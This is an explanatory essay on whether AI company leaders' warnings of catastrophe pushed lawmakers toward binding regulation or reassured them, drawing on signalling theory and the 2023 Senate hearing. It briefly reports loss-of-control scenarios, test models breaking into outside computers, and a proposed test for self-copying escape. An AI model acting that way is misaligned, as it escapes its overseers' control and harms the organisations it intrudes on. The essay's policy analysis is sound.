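# Catastrophic-risk warnings from AI company leaders: did they spur regulation or reassure lawmakers?

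## Who issued the warnings and what is in dispute

Since 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have told legislators and the public that the technology they build could cause mass death or even human extinction. They have continued to build it and have asked governments to regulate it. The danger is usually called catastrophic risk, a term that also covers damage comparable to mass death. Each legislature that writes the concept into law sets its own threshold for it.

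In May 2023, a report in the NZ Herald remarked on how unusual it was for industry leaders to call for tighter regulation of a technology that many of them were racing to build. On 30 November 2026, senior figures at the same three companies again called for limits on AI, within hours of one another. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the companies as begging to be slowed down or stopped. It reported that a similar round of appeals eleven weeks earlier had led to a voluntary agreement and no new laws.

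People who follow AI policy disagree about the effect of such warnings. The warnings may have helped those who want to restrict the companies by law, but they may also have persuaded lawmakers that company leaders understood the danger and were dealing with it, so there was no hurry to legislate.

### The speakers and their companies

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and led it for most of the period in question. On 5 August 2026 he gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). All three signed the risk statement, a one-sentence warning about extinction that the nonprofit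 Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic both present themselves as companies founded for the sake of safety. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Amodei worked there before leaving with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, gives their reasoning. It argues that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably well, and that the most serious problems might show up only in systems close to human ability, so an organisation that wanted to study those problems needed large models of its own. The company later added that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies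 in history* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that this leaves it in "a peculiar position".

Amodei also believes that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead give human control over the future as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

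Not everyone accepts Anthropic's account of itself. Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, considered the charge that Anthropic's leaders had quietly weakened safety commitments and lobbied against strong regulation. On that view, outsiders should treat Anthropic as an ordinary competitor in the AI race. The disagreement matters here because the company's founding story explains why a chief executive would speak frankly about extinction, but also suggests that a well-run company can manage the problem.

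### Frontier models and the two dangers

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, whereas older systems did one thing, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026, which is one reason lawmakers find the category hard to define. They often define it by how much computing power a developer used in training. The executives' own proposals cover only this small class. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared the plans that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis published in the summer of 2026 and found that none called for a broad crackdown on AI.

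When the executives speak of catastrophe they mostly mean one of two things.

The first is misuse. A person or a government uses a capable model to do harm that would otherwise have required rare expertise, above all to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The model needs no goals of its own. It only has to answer questions or write code well enough that many more people can do what few specialists could do before. Anthropic has reported early cases. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) recounts the company's 2025 disclosure that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. In September 2026 the company added that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

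The other danger is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues aims that nobody gave it and people cannot stop it. In 2023 Anthropic compared engineers supervising a system more able than themselves to chess novices, who cannot easily spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The worry grows if AI takes over building better AI, because each new generation would then arrive faster than people could examine the last. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards beforehand, so these episodes fall well short of the feared outcome, though they make it easier to picture. Loss of control does not require AI to rebel. In a November 2026 interview, covered in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026),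 Altman said that control could pass to AI by accident or by design.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts from many countries helped to prepare, lists cyberattacks and biological risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. It also has a category for effects on society, such as lost jobs. Executives talk about jobs too, but their claims about mass death are based on misuse and loss of control.

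According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Neither figure is based on measurement. People inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would hear a 10% chance of a passenger plane crashing.

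### The two readings

On the spur reading, the warnings made demands for outside restriction more credible. A legislator without technical training has to decide whom to believe about a disaster that has not happened. An academic critic may never have seen the newest systems, and a campaigner may dislike the industry. A chief executive has seen the unreleased models and seems to have good reason to keep quiet, since alarmed customers and strict laws both cost money. Listeners tend to give extra weight to a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker if others believe it. The warnings also make it harder for a lobbyist to call a safety bill hysterical when the head of the lobbyist's own company has said that the product might kill everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also argues that talk of extreme risk strengthens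 the case for regulating AI now, because it widens the range of harms that a regulator must consider.

On the reassurance reading, the same warnings reduced pressure for outside restrictions by signalling that responsible experts were managing the risk. Someone who describes a danger in detail, employs researchers to study it and arrives with a plan looks like the right person to leave in charge. The more exotic the danger, the less qualified a legislator feels to overrule that person. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) caustically paraphrases the message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". A listener who sees a chief executive issue the warning and then train a larger model may also reasonably conclude that the danger cannot be very close.

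Critics who favour this second reading often add a less well-supported claim, that executives came to dominate the policy debate by talking about extinction. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out, academics, politicians and civil society figures with no stake in the companies also signed the risk statement, and it is unclear whether talk of extinction made the executives prominent. They ran the companies behind the field's most famous products, so legislators would probably have invited them anyway.

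A single text can support both readings, so the wording of a warning cannot show whether it spurred regulation or reassured lawmakers. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That could reassure a worried senator. In the same essay, he outlines legislation to impose audits and speed limits on the whole industry. The relative influence of these passages depends on how lawmakers responded, and a warning might prompt a bill in one legislature and a friendly round table in another.

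A separate complaint is that the companies want regulation because it would benefit them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry or its largest firms. Sacks argued that big companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models could not. Even if Sacks is right, the warnings would still have added to the pressure for law, as the spur reading predicts. The objection would be to the kind of law that resulted.

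### Sincerity and effect

Much of the public argument concerns whether the executives mean what they say. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insisted in a post that the people building AI do believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he denied that this was "a marketing stunt" and said that many executives tone down their fears for the press. When Hubinger publicly agreed, some commentators saw it as a blunder and others as calculated "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

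Coxon's testimony is evidence about motive, but motive doesn't determine how a warning affects lawmakers. A terrified chief executive's sincere warning may reassure legislators that a conscientious person is in charge. If another executive exaggerates the danger to impress investors, a legislator who believes the claim may write a strict law. If Coxon is right about the toning down, sincere people have been making their own warnings less alarming.

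An essay in Truthdig, *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AI companies to a neighbour called Tom, who announces that his chemistry experiments could kill everyone in the building. The other residents have good reason to call the emergency services even if they suspect Tom of lying. The writer doubts that AI will kill everyone but thinks the companies' statements justify alarm in the same way. Whether listeners believe the speaker is sincere can still change the outcome, since a lawmaker who suspects a sales pitch will discount the warning even if the suspicion is unfair.

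### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

In this debate, "regulation" can refer to binding rules or voluntary commitments. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or an enforcing authority. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, which no authority can enforce directly. American regulators can sometimes punish a company for deceiving its customers about a promise, but they cannot make it keep a promise it has openly withdrawn.

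One of Amodei's proposals shows the difference between a voluntary commitment and a binding rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay in which he called for a slowdown, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. Anthropic could end its voluntary commitment without a fine, but the same measure would be binding if Congress enacted it with penalties. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves".

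Promises of this kind can support either side of the dispute, because politicians can use them as a first draft of a law or cite them instead of passing one. Altman said in September 2026 that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation, which a listener could take as impatience with Congress or as a reason for Congress not to hurry.

### States and Congress

Much of this history takes place in California, partly because US states can pass laws on public safety and business conduct without federal approval. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves most others to the states. If Congress has passed no law on frontier models, a state legislature may pass one, which the governor can sign or veto. Such a law applies to companies that do business in the state, wherever they are based. California has particular leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic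 and Google have their headquarters there and are unlikely to build a separate, less careful model for everyone else.

Preemption means federal law or policy overriding or blocking state law. Valid federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, but the administration can sue the state or attach conditions to federal money.

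Constantin found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all preferred rules led by the US government to a patchwork of state laws. But a call for federal regulation is hard to interpret, because it could mean a strong statute that binds every frontier developer in the country or a weak one that also blocks state laws and could leave the companies with fewer binding rules than before.

The main episodes, in order, are:

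- **May to July 2023:** Altman and Amodei testify before the US Senate, and the three leaders sign the risk statement.
- **Rest of 2023:** governments in the United States and abroad make their first responses.
- **2024:** California considers SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **January 2025 to August 2026:** politicians and companies fight over federal preemption, and AI money enters election campaigns.
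- **2025 to 2026:** state lawmakers quote the executives in support of their own bills.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slowdown, and companies sign the White House accord.
- **October to December 2026:** company leaders renew their calls for binding law.

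## When a warning from an interested party should be believed

A lawmaker listening to Altman or Amodei must decide how much to trust someone who knows more about the subject and also has a stake in the outcome. Economists and political scientists studied this problem long before ChatGPT existed, and psychologists have run experiments on it. Most conclude that the words of a warning matter less than what the speaker stands to gain or lose from it.

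### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without penalty or effort, whether or not it is true, but it can still carry information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows the facts and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. The action affects them both, and the receiver knows what the sender wants. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the range of possible facts is divided into a few intervals, and the message reveals only which interval contains the truth.

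Suppose that the seriousness of a danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a lawmaker wants the strictness of the rules to match it. An executive always wants rules that are 0.1 looser. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual rules and the ones it wants. The lawmaker can't rely on exact reports, because the executive would understate the danger, the lawmaker would correct for that, and the executive would then understate it further. The executive can credibly send at most two different messages, "serious" when the danger is above 0.7 and "manageable" when it is below. The lawmaker then sets the rules at the middle of the reported interval, 0.85 or 0.35. When the danger is exactly 0.7, the executive wants rules of 0.6, which is equally far from both responses. Above 0.7 the executive prefers the stricter response and below it the looser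 one, so the executive gains nothing by misreporting. If the gap between what the two want is 0.25 or more, the lawmaker can't learn anything from the executive's messages.

In this example, alarm is more informative than reassurance. "Serious" places the danger in the top 30% of the range, while "manageable" places it only somewhere in the bottom 70%. But if the executive wanted rules 0.1 stricter than the lawmaker did, the dividing line would move to 0.3, and "serious" would rule out only the bottom 30%. The value of a warning therefore depends on whether the speaker wants stricter or looser rules than the lawmaker does, and people disagree about which the AI companies want.

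Crawford and Sobel also found that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. Before the sender learns the facts, both sides would prefer the equilibrium in which the sender's messages reveal the most, so even a self-interested company loses something when nobody can believe it.

Their model assumes that lying carries no penalty. Other economists assume that a speaker can hide information but cannot lie, because the listener can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, which include the warnings about AI. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, and someone may well expose a false claim about an AI system's test results. A forecast that AI could kill everyone within a decade is much harder to expose as dishonest, so it fits the first model better than a claim about test results does.

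### Advice against the adviser's bias

In 1985 the political scientist Calvert offered a model in which a rational leader can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one. An adviser reduces complicated evidence to a recommendation. One who dislikes regulation will oppose most bills, so a lawmaker learns little from another "no". That adviser says "yes" only when the evidence is strong enough to overcome the dislike. A lawmaker who also leans against the bill might dismiss a mild "yes" from a neutral adviser but would have to take the biased adviser's "yes" seriously.

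A sensible decision maker may therefore seek out advisers who share their leanings, although this habit usually looks like a failure of reasoning. Calvert derived this result without assuming that biased advice is easier to get or more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a proposal's dangers in advance, which matters most to leaders who will have to answer for mistakes.

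The view that these warnings spurred regulation relies on this reasoning. Lawmakers expect a chief executive to resist regulation, so one who calls the product dangerous is more believable, like an adviser who usually says "no" but this time says "yes". The inference fails if lawmakers have misjudged the executive's bias. If alarm helps the company raise money or win favourable rules, lawmakers should expect the warning and give it as little weight as the adviser's routine "no".

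A warning's credibility can also depend on whom else the lawmaker consults. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult two advisers, one who shares the leader's politics and one who knows more but has a stronger bias. If the leader begins by consulting both, a rise in the expert's bias can lead the leader to drop the politically aligned adviser, because doing so keeps the expert truthful. If the bias rises further, the leader drops the expert. A lawmaker who listens mainly to the companies is therefore not necessarily careless, but the model does not justify continuing to do so once the companies' interests diverge too far from the public's.

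### Experiments on statements against interest

One experiment suggests that people give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had students read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal did not persuade students when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

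Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) studied what listeners think in such cases. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes the design. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. Major changes would put the company's finances at risk, and gradual ones might permanently pollute a river. The description left readers neutral. They then read a speech in favour of protecting the river by a lawyer who was running for mayor. Some readers learned that he had past ties to industry, others that he had past ties to environmental groups. The audience for the speech was either company workers or environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

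The speech persuaded readers less when the lawyer's past or his audience had led them to expect it. Readers thought a lawyer with an environmental past was sincere but had a view of the facts distorted by his background. They thought a lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere. The researchers called the first a knowledge bias and the second a reporting bias. When neither his past nor his audience explained the speech, readers were more inclined to conclude that it was based on the facts.

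Critics of the AI companies mostly allege reporting bias, meaning that executives say frightening things because it benefits them. Knowledge bias gets less attention, although it fits the industry at least as well. People who already expected AI to transform the world were the most likely to found or join AI companies, and they now spend their days with others who think the same. They could sincerely overestimate the danger. Coxon insists that his former colleagues mean what they say, which answers the allegation of insincerity but doesn't rule out a shared error.

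Wood noted that several studies had failed to produce the experimental effect. In one of them, by Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who said the expected thing lost a little credibility but persuaded people just as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. She also proposed that listeners may put a message down to bias, even when they can see no motive for it, if it is very far from what they already think. This could apply to warnings of extinction, which are about as extreme as a message can be.

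Legislators also differ from people filling in questionnaires. Wood expected readers to judge the speaker instead of the arguments when the topic did not involve them much and their opinion would have no consequences. A senator's vote has consequences, and senators have staff to read the arguments and lobbyists to dispute them. The experiments make it plausible that a warning gets a better hearing when it goes against the speaker's interest, but they can't show whether a better hearing leads to a statute.

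### Costly signals

A listener who distrusts talk can watch what the speaker does. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed when actions are informative. In his model, employers cannot see how productive applicants are, but they can see their education. In a simple version, an employer gains 1 from a less productive worker and 2 from a more productive one. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5, perhaps because the more productive worker finds studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else.

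Education therefore raises pay by 1. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to get the rise, so he doesn't. The more productive worker spends 0.75 and gains 0.25 overall. The employer can now tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would also separate them, which is why LSE's *Signaling and Screening* (2009), a set of lecture notes, describes an infinite number of equilibria that reveal the truth.

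An expensive signal of concern is credible only if it costs more for companies that aren't worried than for those that are. A safety conference fails this test because it costs the same either way. Support for a law with heavy duties is more revealing. A company that believes in the danger gets something in return for the cost of complying, since the law also binds its rivals and makes a disaster less likely, while a company that thinks the danger is remote gets nothing.

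Imbrie, Daniels and Toner brought this idea to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price after backing down or failing to make good. The price can be political, reputational or monetary. They describe four ways of incurring it:

- A sender ties its hands by making a public commitment before an audience that will notice a breach, such as a promise to test models.
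- Sunk costs are built in from the start. Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms are an example.
- Instalment costs fall due later, as when a developer accepts continuing verification of its systems.
- A sender pays reducible costs up front but may recover them over time, for instance by investing in models that people can interpret more easily.

One of the paper's case studies, on private laboratories, discusses Anthropic's decision to delay its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product. It treats the delay as an instalment cost and as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid frantic corner-cutting. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time. By her account, reported in Fortune (2024), the paper's kinder treatment of Anthropic enraged Altman, who then tried to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.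 If her account is right, a reputation for restraint was worth fighting over by 2023. That complicates the theory, because the value of the reputation offsets part of the sacrifice made to earn it.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* partly concedes this point, noting that companies may think about costs differently from governments. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how developers can show good intentions, asks how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how a signal's meaning shifts once people have an incentive to send it. An early warning from a nervous founder might be quite informative, but if investors and recruits reward it, less nervous founders will learn to give the same warning.

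### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, gave a name to cases in which an industry wants regulation. Yandle recalls reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s and being surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the expensive ones. Some were afraid he would get rid of those rules. He concluded that firms want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully designed regulation can provide it while appearing to serve only the public.

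Yandle's example is the American law that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it shut down their competitors one day a week. Regulators were content because the law was easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances did best when they addressed a genuine public concern. He also thought they lasted, because a rule that comes from a hard-won political bargain has defenders on both sides. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he noted that scholars had since applied the theory to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

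Under this theory, a company's support for a bill is weaker evidence that its warning is sincere. The support makes the warning more credible only if the bill would hurt the company, so a lawmaker needs to know who would bear the burden. A rule that falls on every small developer could protect the largest firms from competition, but that motive is harder to see in a rule that exempts small developers and imposes audits on the firms that asked for it. Sincere fear and commercial interest can also exist in the same AI company, where researchers may fear for humanity while the commercial department would welcome fewer rivals.

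The theory doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about drink. It also doesn't support the view that the warnings reassured lawmakers, since the bootleggers helped keep a binding law in place.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are made up for illustration. A lawmaker starts with a 0.30 estimate of the chance that the danger from AI is grave. She then sees a company act, and asks how likely that action would be if the danger were grave and how likely if it were not.

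| What the lawmaker observes | Probability if the danger is grave | Probability if it is not | Her new belief that the danger is grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that costs the company something | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| A warning that also pays commercially | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Support for a burdensome bill | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| No support for that bill | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

For the costly warning, the probability that the danger is grave and the company warns is 0.30 times 0.9, or 0.27. The probability that the danger is not grave and the company warns anyway is 0.70 times 0.3, or 0.21. Since the company has warned, only these two possibilities remain, and their probabilities add up to 0.48. The probability that the danger is grave is therefore 0.27 divided by 0.48, or about 0.56. The other figures follow in the same way.

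How much a warning changes the lawmaker's mind depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The warning that goes against the company's interests is three times as likely if the danger is grave, whereas the profitable one is barely more likely, so it has little effect. A company that sees a grave danger has only an even chance of backing the bill, perhaps because it dislikes the drafting. Its support is still strong evidence, because a company that saw no such danger would almost never back the bill.

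The lawmaker may also see a company issue a profitable warning and then refuse to support the bill. If the warning and the refusal are independent given whether the danger is grave, her belief that it is grave falls to about 0.20, which is lower than before the company warned her.

People disagree about which figures fit the real companies. In April 2026, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous and gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences. Holding back a product looks expensive, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* points out that restricting a model and publicising the restriction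 are separate choices, and that doing both brought Anthropic a commercial and reputational win. The commentator does not doubt Anthropic's honesty, but notes that OpenAI released a model with similar hacking abilities in the normal way.

### How reassurance can cancel alarm

To decide whether to legislate, the lawmaker must judge both whether the danger is grave and whether the developers can manage it by themselves. Let p be the chance of grave danger and q the chance that the developers can manage it. Her case for outside rules then depends on p(1 − q), the chance that the danger is grave and the developers cannot manage it. This simplification leaves out what the rules would cost and whether they would work.

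Before the warning, p is 0.30 and q is 0.2, so the product is 0.24. The executive gives the costly kind of warning, which raises p to 0.56. But the lawmaker is also impressed by the executive's candour, research staff and plans, which raises q to 0.6. The product falls to about 0.23, so she has slightly less reason to legislate than before, even though she takes the danger almost twice as seriously.

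q would have to rise to about 0.57 for this warning to leave her case for rules unchanged. If it rises less than that, she favors rules more than before, as the spur reading predicts. The profitable warning raises p only to 0.33, so a rise in q from 0.2 to 0.26 is enough to cancel its effect. A company that people suspect of exaggerating may therefore reassure lawmakers more than it alarms them, provided that they still think it competent.

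The theory of advice gives reason to doubt that q should rise so much. A careful listener would discount an executive's claim that "we know how to handle it" more heavily than the warning that "this could kill people", because the claim nearly always serves the company's interest, while the warning may run against it. The reassurance reading therefore requires either a lawmaker who is less sceptical than the theory recommends or some solid ground for confidence, such as a record of holding back dangerous models.

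An act of restraint is ambiguous because it is evidence about both the risk and the company. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a lawmaker could reasonably conclude that the model was dangerous and also that the company was responsible. The company's conduct may even raise her confidence in the whole industry, though the least careful developer could cause the disaster. Support for a binding rule is less ambiguous because the speaker is saying that voluntary restraint, including the speaker's own, will not be enough.

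### Four tests for the policy episodes

None of these probabilities is observable, but the theory suggests four things to check in each episode.

If a bill's sponsor quotes a chief executive's warning to argue for binding duties such as mandatory audits, that is some evidence that the warning spurred regulation. If a lawmaker instead praises the executive's sense of responsibility and proposes to wait, the warning may have been reassuring. Quotations are imperfect evidence because politicians often decide first and look for support afterwards. A quotation is stronger evidence if the lawmaker had been undecided or opposed, or if the warning shaped what the bill required.

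*Does the speaker back the actual bill?* A general call for regulation commits the speaker to little, because everyone can imagine a law they would like, whereas a bill has definitions, deadlines and penalties. Support is stronger evidence of sincerity while the outcome is in doubt than after passage has become likely, and a company that endorses a bill only after the sponsor has removed the burdensome parts has given up less. A company may also oppose a bill because it is badly written, so the company's stated objections and any alternative text it offers need examining before anyone treats its opposition as proof of insincerity.

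A warning that leads to a statute with penalties has not reassured lawmakers enough to keep them from legislating. It is more likely to have reassured them if officials cite voluntary company promises as a reason to delay legislation. Those promises can also serve as a first draft of a law, so it helps to check what happened over the next year or two.

A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up, such as revenue, a release date, or freedom from inspection. The sacrifice counts for most when the speaker knew beforehand what it would lose and chose to accept the loss. An episode in June 2026 shows why that condition matters. On 12 June the Trump administration barred non-US nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered even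 foreign employees of American companies, that Anthropic suspended access for all users a day later, and that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks.

Critics accused Anthropic of helping to bring the export ban on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of the companies' public statements that year. About five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. If the critics are right, warnings can hurt the company that issues them. But Anthropic probably did not foresee the ban, so the ban is little evidence of how sincere its earlier warnings were. CSET calls such signals "inadvertently costly". Warnings issued since June 2026 are better evidence of sincerity, because every chief executive now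 knows that a government may respond by cutting off customers.

The tests can conflict within one episode. A company might support a binding bill that would burden it little, or make a real sacrifice that persuades lawmakers not to regulate it. In such cases, the lawmakers' response is better evidence of the warning's effect than the speaker's support and sacrifices, which are more useful for judging how far the lawmakers should have believed it.

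### The counterfactual problem

Suppose a chief executive warns of catastrophe in spring and a legislature passes a strict law in autumn. It is hard to attribute the law to the warning because no one can observe what the legislature would have done if the executive had said nothing. The models were also becoming more capable, incidents were making the news, and scientists with no stake in the companies were issuing their own warnings, any of which could have led legislators to vote the same way.

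It is not obvious how to separate the effect of Anthropic's warning about Mythos from the effect of the model's abilities. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the model rapidly accelerated the debate about AI and cybersecurity because it showed that AI could exploit software flaws by itself. That would make the model's abilities the main cause and the executives' words a minor one. Yet the public learned about those abilities largely because Anthropic chose to publish them, and the system card was both a demonstration and a warning.

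Plans for regulation may also prompt the warnings, rather than the reverse. Executives who expect a law may call for regulation in the hope of shaping it. Lawmakers who already want a bill invite the witnesses most likely to help, much as Calvert's rational decision maker seeks out congenial advice. In both cases, warnings and laws would appear together even if the warnings had changed nobody's mind.

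Once the public expects the heads of AI companies to speak about danger, a chief executive's silence also sends a message. In the worked example with the costly warning, a lawmaker who heard no warning would lower her estimate from 0.30 to about 0.06. Warnings should therefore be compared with silence, which would have left legislators less concerned. By that comparison, even a warning that only kept concern at its existing level would have had an effect.

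Some evidence can reduce the uncertainty about whether a warning influenced lawmakers. The warning is a more likely cause if a legislator adopts an executive's specific proposal, or changes position soon after a hearing and cites the testimony as the reason. Comparing legislatures also helps, because they all see the same new models but do not all hear from the same executives. So does checking the order of events, because an alarming incident cannot explain the effect of a warning that came before it. In many episodes, though, this evidence can establish at most that a warning was one of several causes, or that lawmakers found it useful for something they already meant to do.

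## The Senate testimony and the one-sentence risk statement of 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the industry's methods. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists thirteen senators present, four of them from outside the subcommittee.

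### What Altman warned of and asked for

Extinction hardly came up at the Senate hearing. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, then asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman gave a fairly optimistic answer about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but did not describe how. Senators spent most of the morning on elections, copyright, privacy and children. Near the end, Altman said this focus on current risks was appropriate, though they should also discuss more capable systems.

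His requests were more specific than his warning. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English, and Altman gave him three:

- A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
- Models would have to pass safety tests before release. One would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
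- Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit compliance.

Altman also agreed with Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. He wanted the United States to lead on international standards and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent.

Altman said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that small startups and open-source projects needed room to work. A rule designed to keep out small competitors would do the opposite. But when Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that a licensing scheme could cover something so vast, he replied that he meant it for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He did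 not mean it for what models could do at the time, so by his account OpenAI needed no licence for GPT-4, the model it was selling.

Altman was less clear when Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which abilities should trigger the rules. Speaking off the cuff, he suggested the ability to help create novel biological agents and the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. Marcus had already told the senators about research in which opinionated chatbots changed their users' views, so the second threshold might have covered products already on sale. The burden Altman's proposal would place on OpenAI depended on the thresholds Congress chose.

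### How the senators answered

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, called the hearing historic. He could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". Calvert's theory of biased advice would predict his surprise. Durbin doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise. He still asked which agency could do the job and said he hoped the country would create one, though a lawmaker with that doubt might have left matters to the companies.

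Graham made the most direct use of Altman's testimony to argue for restriction. He argued that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and got Altman to agree that AI tools should need one too. He then criticized IBM's Montgomery, who preferred to have existing regulators police particular uses of AI, and said he could not understand how anyone could think such a technology needed no agency. Altman's agreement had made IBM's position harder to defend. But Graham raised the idea of a licence himself, in a leading question to Altman, so he may well have held it before the hearing. Peter Welch of Vermont certainly wanted an agency already. He told the witnesses that Congress absolutely had to have one, and mentioned that he had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before.

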